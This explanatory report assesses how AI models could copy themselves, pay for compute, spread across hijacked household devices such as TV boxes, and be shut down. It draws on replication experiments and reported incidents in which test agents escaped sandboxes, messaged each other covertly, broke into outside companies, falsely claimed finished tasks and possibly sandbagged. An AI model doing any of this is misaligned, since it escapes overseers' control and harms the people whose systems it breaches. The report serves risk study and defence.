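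The conditions favoured the worm in most respects. Every machine had at least one weakness and could be reached from every other, and the network had no system for detecting or stopping intruders. But the model was a small one from 2025, and the researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide. When they gave the worm published information about weaknesses that became known only after the model's training ended, it gained full control of the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A model's training date therefore does not firmly limit which machines it can attack.

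### Why success on the parts does not give success on the whole

When the published evidence consists of scores on separate parts of replication, multiplying them doesn't give a reliable success rate for the whole sequence. If a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on each of four parts, multiplying the rates gives about 13 per cent, but the real figure could be far lower or far higher.

A model that averages 60 per cent across four parts of the process could still have no chance of completing all of it. It might score 80 per cent on three parts and zero on the fourth, and if it always fails an identity check, skill at other tasks will not get it past. Black and colleagues therefore say that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate by the route they describe, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

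Palisade's results include an example of that failure. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of its target in 30 runs but started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only 15 of them. A list of component skills would probably omit this hand-off. In later stages, runs often failed because the transfer took too long or because the record of the work grew longer than the model could handle at once. Separate tests of each part miss problems that build up over a long job, because each test starts with a clean record.

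A model's success rate on the whole task can also be higher than the product of its success rates at each stage. Multiplying those rates assumes that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely, but a model that copes well with an unfamiliar machine is likely to cope well throughout. Retries also help, though probably less than they would if attempts on the same machine were independent. Independent attempts would raise the 44 per cent success rate in Guan and colleagues' experiment to 82 per cent after three tries and more than 99 per cent after ten. On average, though, attempts on about ten of the 33 machines were still failing after a week, which suggests that repeated attempts on the same machine tend to fail for the same reason.

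Retries also help less when a failure can prevent or hinder later attempts. The Fudan agent that shut down its own model got no second attempt, and outside a laboratory a failed break-in may alert the people who run the network.

### How a test can miss the ability

The simplest reason a test might miss a model's ability to copy itself is that it includes too few attempts. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail all ten trials in 35 per cent of tests, so some of the 21 models that Pan and colleagues classed as unable may have had the ability. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent. That rate would be more than enough for a copy that could try several times a day.

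Weak agent software can hide just as much of a model's ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model for hacking tasks and raised the model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a success rate of 25 per cent, the model had to generate only about 13 per cent as much text with the improved software as with the original. AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do, partly because it often cannot give them further training. Kinniment and colleagues found slight evidence that such training might help. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more of their tasks than an earlier version.

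Some failures have little to do with skill. Black and colleagues saw models claim to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation. An evaluator who counts these failures as inability will understate the risk. Refusals are also inconsistent. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs at the first step of the chain, none of 114 at the second and 78 per cent at the third.

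A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, though it cautions that its monitoring could have missed some cases.

### How a test can overstate it

In nearly all these trials, researchers told the models to replicate, so the success rates can overstate the risk from a model without such instructions. According to Transformer, AISI found that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so after researchers gave them control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure.

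The results also depend on what counts as success. Palisade counted any copy that answered requests, whether or not it could make further copies. Guan and colleagues counted infected machines, but most of those machines could not run a model and would have stopped attacking if the GPU machines had gone offline.

Finally, the researchers supplied the targets. With hour-long attempts and a success rate of one in three, a copy in Palisade's laboratory could make about eight more copies a day, 40 times the invented rate of 0.20 used earlier. There is little reason to expect that rate outside the laboratory, because the prompt named a target with the right hardware. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough GPU memory, but they did not test how hard this is. Few servers on the open internet qualify today, though capable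 models are shrinking and GPUs are becoming more common. A copy that cannot find such a server would have to rent one, and none of the end-to-end tests required a model to earn the money for that.

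## Earning money and renting compute

A copy on a rented server keeps running only while its income covers the rent. The rent depends mostly on the model's size, because the weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them.

### What a copy costs per day

Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that succeeded in about a third of Palisade's trials, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 54 gigabytes. That fits on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour*. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, needs 1,488 gigabytes at the same precision. Operators often store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead, which halves or quarters the memory but lowers quality somewhat.

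Sellers often rent out H100s in servers of eight. Amazon's cloud business charges $47.757 an hour for such a server, payable in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The server's 640 gigabytes of memory are too little for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. The H200, a later chip, has 141 gigabytes according to IntuitionLabs, so eight of them are enough.

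EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives market rates for 28 November 2026 of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200. The table below uses those rates and two invented figures: starting another copy costs a week's rent, and a copy lasts ten days on average. By the budget rule given earlier, the population holds steady if each copy earns 1.7 times its rent, which covers its own rent and a tenth of the cost of its replacement each day. A copy that earns twice its rent can pay for a second copy after a week.

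| Model and precision | Chips | Rent per day | Daily income to hold numbers steady | Daily income to fund a second copy in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | 1 H100 | $71 | $120 | $142 |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 8 H100s | $566 | $963 | $1,133 |
| GLM-5.2, 8 bits | 8 H200s | $1,321 | $2,246 | $2,642 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 16 H200s | $2,642 | $4,491 | $5,284 |

The small copy must earn $2.95 an hour to pay its rent, which is less than human freelancers in rich countries usually charge. A copy of GLM-5.2 at 8 bits must earn $55 an hour, day and night, before it can save anything. But one running model can handle many requests at once, so a copy with enough customers could spread its rent over several jobs.

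A copy's rent would depend on the terms it could get. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate among 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A new customer without a contract would probably pay closer to the advertised rate, or about $85 a day. Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 on 1 October, Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports, which comes to $108 a day. In June, H100s were available for $0.95 an hour on a marketplace where the owner can interrupt the rental, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev. At that rate a copy would pay $23 a day but lose its machine more often.

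Buying a server instead of renting makes sense only for a copy that expects to run for a long time. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s. That equals eight to ten months of rent at the November rate. A person would also have to take delivery of the server and plug it in.

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January 2026 by 160 per cent for the H200 and 35 per cent for the H100, so a copy must earn proportionally more to break even. Even renters with enough money could not always get a chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, rental capacity without a long contract had sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and customers who had chips were keeping them.

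Small copies can avoid the shortage by renting older chips. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on hardware that large AI companies have little use for.

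### What agents have earned

Models can already do some work that people pay for. By mid-2025, the best models AISI tested could complete more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a human at least an hour, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. One such job a day might pay for the small copy's compute. But to run a business, the copy would also have to find customers, control its spending and avoid being cheated, and agents have done badly at this when researchers put them in charge of real businesses.

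Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has run several of these experiments. In 2026 it took a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, designed the shop and hired staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, and that Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's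 AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, which also started badly. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in its first weeks the café made $5,700 in sales, while the agent spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. The agent arranged electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits competently, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, apparently because earlier orders were no longer in the text it could see. A copy that had to manage its own accounts for months would face the same difficulty.

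Customers exploited the agents too. Observer reports that Anthropic staff talked an earlier agent, which ran a vending machine in their office, into steep discounts, and that the machine lost money at first. Another vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the whole stock, according to Slashdot. An escaped copy would be an even easier target because it could not go to court.

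Running a shop is a harsher test of earning ability than selling software online, which needs no premises. Four months' rent on Luna's shop comes to $30,000, nearly half of the reported loss, and SFist notes that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. In other respects the test was easier, because Andon Labs supplied the starting capital and formally employed the shop's staff, and its founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Each experiment also followed only one business, so the results can't be used to estimate a success rate.

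A population could grow even if most copies failed in this way. If one copy in fifty found profitable work and passed its method to its successors, those successors would make up a growing share of the population as the others ran out of money. The losses at Andon Labs are therefore evidence that a typical copy would not cover its costs, but they are weaker evidence about whether the best of many attempts would succeed.

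### Why lawful income should fall

A licensed company can offer any lawful work that an escaped copy can do, using the same model or a better one. The company doesn't have to hide, it can advertise, sign contracts and negotiate lower rents, and it rarely has to replace a server because somebody has shut it down. If companies compete until the price of the work is close to their costs, a rival running Qwen3.6-27B could charge just over $71 for a day's output. The escaped copy would lose money at that price, because it needs $120 to maintain its numbers in the earlier example.

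Profitable AI work also pushes up the rent for chips. If a day's use of an H100 earns $200, companies will rent more H100s until the rent rises or the price of the work falls. Either way, the surplus shrinks, and most of what remains goes to the chips' owners. The rent increases of 2026 fit this account, though they also have other causes, such as demand for chips to train new models.

Competition takes time to push prices down to cost, and a copy that found a neglected niche could support itself until competitors arrived. Lawful work is therefore more likely to support copies early, before companies widely offer the same service. If a developer's tests miss a new model's ability to replicate autonomously, they may miss it during the period when the model's earnings are highest.

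Copies that commit fraud avoid most of this competition because licensed companies won't enter the business. Victims don't compare prices, so a cheaper chatbot doesn't reduce income from fraud. It is instead limited by the number of people who can be deceived, banks that block suspicious transfers, and human criminals who use the same models against the same victims. Crime also makes copies easier to notice, so those that earn more from it may be shut down sooner.

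The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, or about $45 million a day. One per cent of that would pay for about 3,800 small copies at $120 a day each, or about 200 copies of GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. The total is only a rough guide to the upper limit on criminal income, because many victims never report their losses to the FBI and criminals keep only part of what victims lose. It suggests that crime could fund thousands of small copies, but that millions of copies would require crime on a much larger scale than today's.

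### Opening an account and keeping it

A copy can use its money only if a seller accepts it. Renting a server usually requires an account and a means of payment, and the bank or payment company that handles the payment has its own rules about whom it serves. Many financial businesses must verify their customers' identities, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). Even if a copy passes these checks, the seller can later review its account and close it. If the copy has paid in advance, it may also lose the unused rent.

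The models that Black and colleagues tested struggled with RepliBench's identity checks. AISI later reported high scores for newer models on obtaining money and compute, but these were averages for broad groups of tasks, which could rise even if models still failed every identity check. It is therefore still unclear whether a current model could open and keep an account by itself.

The question matters less when humans help. The agents in the Andon Labs experiments were backed by a real company, and a criminal who runs copies for profit can likewise have people deal with the seller on the model's behalf.

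It is also becoming normal for software to make payments. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new releases increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. Banks that once treated automated purchases as a warning sign will have more legitimate ones to sort through.

### The dispute over blocking payment

AI safety researchers have debated on internet forums whether defenders could cut copies off from rented compute. Sceptics of the threat accept that crime is hard to stop but think that paying for compute is relatively easy to block. They reason that the buyer has to deal with an identifiable business, and that a growing population of copies has to spend more, which makes it easier to notice. On this view, copies could steal a good deal of money and still have trouble using it to make more copies.

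Others reply that defenders would have to police everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s, and such servers are too common for this to work. GPUs are spread around the world with little tracking, and if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep theirs loose to attract business. One participant reported renting three such servers the week before without an identity check.

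Market data supports the claim that there are many sellers. Sarı tracks prices at 75 providers, and on some marketplaces individual hosts set their own terms. The anecdote about the three servers is weaker evidence, because it dates from 2024, before the shortage, and because a seller that skips a formal identity check may still learn who the customer is from the payment.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who doubt that a block would work mainly claim that eliminating every copy would be hard, and some of them concede that governments could keep copies away from most of the world's GPUs. The sceptics, on the other side, care more about whether copies could become numerous or powerful enough to matter. Both sides could be right if an imperfect block let some copies survive but kept their population small.

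It would also affect large models much more than small ones. Participants in the same debate considered a frontier model with 10 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits would need about 20 servers of eight H100s. Renting those servers at the November rate costs roughly $11,300 a day. A new customer who wants 160 scarce chips will also attract more scrutiny than one who wants a single chip. Rules aimed at large rentals could therefore restrict the most capable copies while doing little to stop a 27-billion-parameter model.

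### Values that make growth positive

Blocking payments can stop growth even if some payments get through. Suppose again that each attempt to start a copy costs a week's rent, which is lost if the seller rejects or closes the account before the copy starts work. If half of the attempts fail, each new copy costs two weeks' rent on average, and if nine in ten fail, it costs ten weeks' rent. The next table gives the daily income above which a population of small copies grows, at a rent of $71 a day.

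| Share of attempts that fail | Average life of 30 days | Average life of 10 days | Average life of 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $87 | $120 | $319 |
| Half | $104 | $170 | $566 |
| Nine in ten | $236 | $566 | $2,549 |

Copies that each earn $150 a day and last ten days would multiply if every replication attempt succeeded, but would die out if half of the attempts failed. At $600 a day, perhaps from fraud, the population would grow in every case except the harshest. The income needed for growth is about 19 times as high for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits in every case, or $2,246 a day if copies last ten days and no attempts fail.

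The agents that ran Andon Labs' shop and café lost money, and copies that did no better would not grow under any of these conditions. In every case, copies that rent servers would have to earn somewhat more than the rent to grow. For a small model, that could take as little as one or two hour-long software jobs a day from paying customers. The figures for failed attempts and average life are harder to judge, because no published experiment has let copies rent servers from real sellers and recorded how long their accounts lasted. A copy running on a hijacked device would not have to pay rent.

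## Running copies on hijacked household devices

Running a copy on a hijacked device requires no rent, but the devices that are easiest to hijack are among the worst at running a language model. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, studied this trade-off in October 2026. They focused on internet-connected household products, such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens, which The Straits Times notes are typically poorly secured. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on such devices. The number of copies might take days to double, but defenders would have no central machine to switch off.

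The evidence comes from separate experiments. Researchers ran a model on a group of TV boxes, had a small model install another on varied hardware, and let a much larger model spread through a simulated network. No model running on household devices copied itself to more of them in any of these experiments.

### A model split across fifteen TV boxes

The researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in all, and used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 26 gigabytes, but each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, so the model had to be split across several boxes. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculations, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Each box ran its layers and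 passed the result to the next box. The last box produced a token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and the process began again for the next token.

Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes, and a day yields about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. This is far too slow for a chatbot but workable for a copy that runs unattended.

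Hijacked boxes would probably be slower than the fifteen test boxes, which shared a fast local network. Few homes contain fifteen such boxes, so a real group would have to span many households. If each hand-over took an extra tenth of a second, the group's speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.25 tokens a second. According to Tom's Hardware, 4 gigabytes of memory is also generous for a cheap TV box. Boxes with half as much would have to form groups of about thirty.

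A model split in this way also breaks easily, because every token has to pass through all fifteen boxes. If each box is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are available only 46 per cent of the time. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* claims that unplugging any one box would leave the network undisturbed, which is true of a large botnet as a whole but not of the group that contains the box. Spare boxes that hold the same layers would make the group more reliable, but the same number of devices would then support fewer copies.

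### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

The researchers themselves had divided Gemma among the boxes, but escaped copies would have to do this without help. An experienced programmer can spend hours getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, because they have to find software that suits the machine's chip and operating system and then work through the errors. Zhou and Freeman gave this job to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, which had to install the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B and get it to produce output. Qwen succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware.

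This result is good evidence of what a language model could add to a worm, because a small model did by itself the kind of adaptation that, according to Michael Bailey, people had to do for the Mirai botnet.

Success on eight types of hardware is weaker evidence about household devices. The types listed by Tom's Hardware include Apple computers, Intel Xeon servers, a PC with a high-end gaming card, and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. The closest to a household device is the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia circuit board. Many people have run models on hardware like this and published instructions, whereas the maker of an off-brand oven may publish nothing. Success on eight types also doesn't mean that most attempts succeed. Qwen3.5-9B had a success rate of 45 per cent when it worked without any record of earlier attempts.

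### Notes that copies inherit

That rate rose to between 61 and 84 per cent over six generations when new instances of the model could read what their predecessors had learned. According to 华尔街见闻, when an instance got stuck, the agent software started a new one and gave it the error messages, debugging notes and list of failed strategies that the previous instance had left. Nobody retrained the model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* places the 84 per cent at the fifth generation.

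Even without notes, three independent attempts, each with a 45 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time, so repeated attempts can look like learning. 华尔街见闻 presents the higher figures as the success rates of later generations, not as totals over several attempts. If that is right, the notes did help. The best check would be to give other instances the same number of attempts without the notes.

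If the success rate of each attempt rose from 45 to 84 per cent and nothing else changed, the hypothetical population that doubles every seven days would instead double every two and a half days.

The same gain cannot repeat for long, however, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Starting from 45 per cent, better notes could multiply the number of new copies by at most 2.2. Further gains would require notes that also speed up installation or help with devices on which earlier copies had failed. Copies spreading through different homes would need notes from one kind of device to help with another kind, which the experiment did not test.

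The researchers let Qwen3.5-9B consult a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, when it ran into trouble, but the small model's results did not improve. According to 华尔街见闻, it was too confused to come up with the right questions. This makes it less likely that weak copies on household devices could rely on a commercial model for the difficult parts.

### Spreading through eight simulated devices

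For the spreading test, the researchers set up eight machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device, and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the others, copy its files to them, start Llama 3.1 8B on each, and launch a successor there to continue the process. An agent controlled by GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

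The researchers made two parts of the task much easier than they would be outside a laboratory. Every device accepted connections without a password, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The model in control also ran on a separate server throughout, so it didn't have to fit on the devices.

Switching off that server would have ended the spread on all eight devices at once. The experiment shows that a capable model can complete the steps in order many times, but the network it created was much easier to shut down than the one the researchers warn about.

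*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) summarises the objections: the experiments were simplified, the controlling model ran elsewhere, and the results do not show self-replication. Tom's Hardware also says that Anthropic has not proved that a small model can copy itself across consumer hardware on its own. These objections are correct about the experiment, but they have less force against Zhou and Freeman's conclusion, which is a forecast about models that did not yet exist. The study itself reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still make mistakes when they try to combine the steps.

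Weaker models did complete the sequence when GLM-5.2 directed them. An attacker could therefore combine one large copy on a rented server with many small ones on hijacked devices. At the rates given earlier, the large copy would cost about $1,300 a day at 8 bits. The server's provider could stop that copy by closing the account.

### The "floor", the "ceiling" and the forecast

Zhou and Freeman say the least capable model that can complete the whole sequence (the "floor") is still more capable than the most capable model the target devices can run (the "ceiling"), La Nouvelle Tribune reports. In their tests, the floor was GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, while the largest model they ran on the TV boxes had 26 billion. If each box held as many parameters as in the Gemma experiment, a group would need about 430 boxes to hold GLM-5.2.

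Cheap household devices could run models capable of replicating themselves if the devices improved or if small models became more capable. The researchers expect small models to improve enough first. They measured how quickly small models have been improving with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one measure of general ability. If that pace continues, a model of about 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that copy their own weights from device to device may become possible soon afterwards.

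In tests by Pan and colleagues, models with greater general ability were more successful at copying themselves, which gives some reason to trust a general index here. But two models with the same overall score can differ in how reliably they finish long tasks, and the small models failed on long tasks.

The minimum capability needed may also be lower or higher than GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to pass, but a somewhat weaker model that the researchers did not test might have passed too, in which case the forecast date is too late. GLM-5.2 passed only because the test devices were easy to get into. If real devices require more skill, the minimum is higher and the date is too early.

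Whether a model can spread by copying itself also depends heavily on the hardware. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread its own weights through deliberately vulnerable GPU servers, which were powerful enough to run a model capable of replicating. Cheap household devices were not, and in November La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger of models replicating on them as theoretical.

A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still be slow on TV boxes. The forecast is about ability, not speed, and the figure of 0.39 tokens a second came from a model of nearly the same size. Faster copying would require better devices, models that do the same work with fewer tokens, or more efficient software.

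### What two million devices could compute

To estimate how much such a population could do, Zhou and Freeman imagined one the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At fifteen boxes per copy, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. The researchers estimated that the combined computing power would be equal to roughly 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

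华尔街见闻 reports a total output of 80,000 tokens a second, which does not match the measured speed. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 groups produce about 52,000. Reaching 80,000 would require either 0.6 tokens a second from each group or about three million boxes. Groups that handle several requests at once might explain the difference, since otherwise fourteen of a group's boxes are idle while one works. If 80,000 tokens a second corresponds to 40 chips, 52,000 corresponds to 26.

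At the November rate of $2.95 an hour each, 40 H100s cost about $2,800 a day to rent, or about a seventh of a cent per infected box. Five rented servers would do the same work as the two million infected TV boxes. Cheap TV boxes are therefore a poor source of computing power for a criminal who can open an account with a hosting company.

Forty chips can still produce a lot of text. At 52,000 tokens a second, the botnet could write about 22 million 200-token messages a day, enough for large-scale fraud. Reading and answering the replies would use much of its capacity, though. Copies can't do this work while they are replicating, so a population growing as fast as possible does little other harm until it slows down.

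The estimate of 40 chips assumes that every device is a TV box like the ones in the test. Zhou and Freeman point out that a real population could include better hardware, run different models on different machines, and have many devices that hold no weights. A gaming PC that produced 39 tokens a second would match 100 groups, or 1,500 boxes. The number of hijacked devices is therefore a poor guide to a botnet's computing power, most of which may come from its better machines.

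Besides computing power, a hijacked device provides an internet connection and a residential IP address. Ordinary botnets already use both for attacks without a language model. Two million devices could therefore do a lot of harm even if the models running on them were too slow to contribute much.

### How long the growth would take

Growing from one group to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. Zhou and Freeman say only that the doubling time could be a matter of days, so the table shows three possible values. The last column assumes that at most two million suitable boxes exist, so growth slows as the supply runs low.

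| Doubling time | One group to 133,000 | 100 groups to 133,000 | One group to 90 per cent of a limited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 34 days | 21 days | 40 days |
| 5 days | 85 days | 52 days | 101 days |
| 10 days | 170 days | 104 days | 202 days |

Most of the growth comes at the end. If the population doubles every five days, it has only about 365 groups, or 5,500 boxes, after six weeks. Defenders would then have another six weeks before it reached two million boxes, but they would first have to notice a population less than 0.3 per cent of that size.

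The researchers also estimated that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need about 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new host, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. If every attempt succeeded and no copies disappeared, the number of copies would double about every two to four days at Gemma's pace. Finding devices, breaking into them and recovering from failures would add to that time.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each. That figure adds up the work of all the agents, and the calendar time would be much shorter because the copies work in parallel. If each group of fifteen devices had to spend 28 hours on every device in a new group, the population would double every 12 days and reach two million devices in about seven months. If the devices were alike and one solution worked for all fifteen, it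 could reach that size in two weeks. The speed of spread therefore depends heavily on how often a copy can reuse its work, including through its inherited notes.

Ordinary malware is much faster because its steps are written in advance, so it can start running within seconds when the target matches what its author expected. Tom's Hardware suggests that a hybrid would be more practical, with conventional code for routine steps and a model only for unexpected problems. On familiar devices, such a program could be faster than the figures in the table. It would also need far fewer working models, making it closer to an adaptable worm than to a population of AI copies.

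### Persistence without growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September of a persistent botnet. For a botnet to persist, each copy has to produce only one working successor before it disappears. At a 45 per cent success rate and 28 to 51 hours per attempt, Qwen3.5-9B would need about 2.6 to 4.7 days on average to make one. The inherited notes raised the success rate to 84 per cent, which would shorten the average to about 1.4 to 2.5 days. Many people would not notice a problem with a TV box in that time.

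Those figures leave out the time to find and enter new devices, and they assume that the copy can do the whole job, which Qwen3.5-9B could not. They are also too favourable for a model that depends on many boxes at once. If each box stays infected and working for 60 days on average, a group of fifteen without spares loses its first box after about four days. At Gemma's faster installation time of 71 hours, the population would still grow slowly, but at 150 hours it would die out. Groups that could replace a lost box would last longer but would spend time on repairs.

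If such a botnet stayed the same size, its harm would not compound unless the copies moved to better hardware or somebody released a more capable small model that they could download. Botnets routinely receive software updates, and an update that installed a better model could make every copy more capable at once.

In passages quoted by Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Zhou and Freeman describe a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices as one possibility. They do not claim that household devices are the most likely place for escaped copies to run, and they also mention a model skilled enough to break into data centres quickly and a model that obtains computing power through scams. They advise making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

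## Shutting copies down

No single company or authority could shut down a botnet spread across millions of homes, but copies running elsewhere are easier to reach. The table lists the main takedown routes, starting with the most centralised.

| Who acts | What alerts them | How fast | Which copies they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, on its own servers | Monitoring of the model, security alerts | Minutes to days after staff decide to act | Agents running on those servers |
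| A company selling access to a model | Misuse filters, unusual use | Minutes to hours | Agents that call that model |
| Hosting and cloud companies | Unpaid bills, complaints, odd traffic | Hours to days | Copies on rented servers |
| Banks and payment companies | Failed identity checks, fraud reports | Days, or until the next bill | Copies that pay their own rent |
| Internet providers | Reports of infected addresses | About a day if they quarantine customers | Copies on home and office connections |
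| Device owners | A faulty device, a notice from the provider | Days to years | Copies on their own devices |

The times are rough, and only those in the last two rows are based on measurements, which were of ordinary botnets. Withdrawing access to a model does not stop a copy that holds its own weights.

### The developer's own servers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Cotra was one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had started the agents as separate test runs, and they had not copied themselves.

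OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. The breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, eight weeks after the first access and nine days after the breach began. For most of this time, some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble but had not understood them. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced an alert to the test on 27 June, but the staff on call told them they did not need to stop it.

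Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still switch the agents off. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July, and found and stopped one overlooked version on 29 July. Responders also had to remove what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents with similar control over the machines that run the model might be able to obstruct a shutdown.

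An earlier clean-up had failed quickly. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, then rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

OpenAI could stop the agents because their models were still on its machines. According to its summary, the agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. The summary doesn't mention any copying of model weights, but it doesn't explicitly rule it out. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigation by METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, so it can't settle whether weights were copied. Over the next six days, the agents were trying to get further into OpenAI's own network.

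Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents, although fewer agents were involved. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from misconfigured tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that the earliest of these cases dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. The delays were therefore about three months for the April case and seven months for the January case.

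The break-ins themselves were much shorter. Each of the seven single-agent runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and all of them ended before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the problem. A copy with its own weights and server would have no such time limit. Even a short run can have effects that outlast it, since one agent published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. Anthropic's account describes no copying of weights or attempts to hide evidence.

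Both companies have since strengthened their monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. After a severe alert, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be automatic. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. However, a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the target was simulated. These results probably overstate how well the systems would catch something new, because the tests used known incidents and OpenAI had already improved its monitor using findings from its investigation.

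Agents could also hide inside a developer and use its computing power. The developer could still shut them down, but might not know that it needed to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that their internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months. Cotra, giving a personal view after the July attack, thinks frontier agents will probably be able to maintain a covert deployment within six months.

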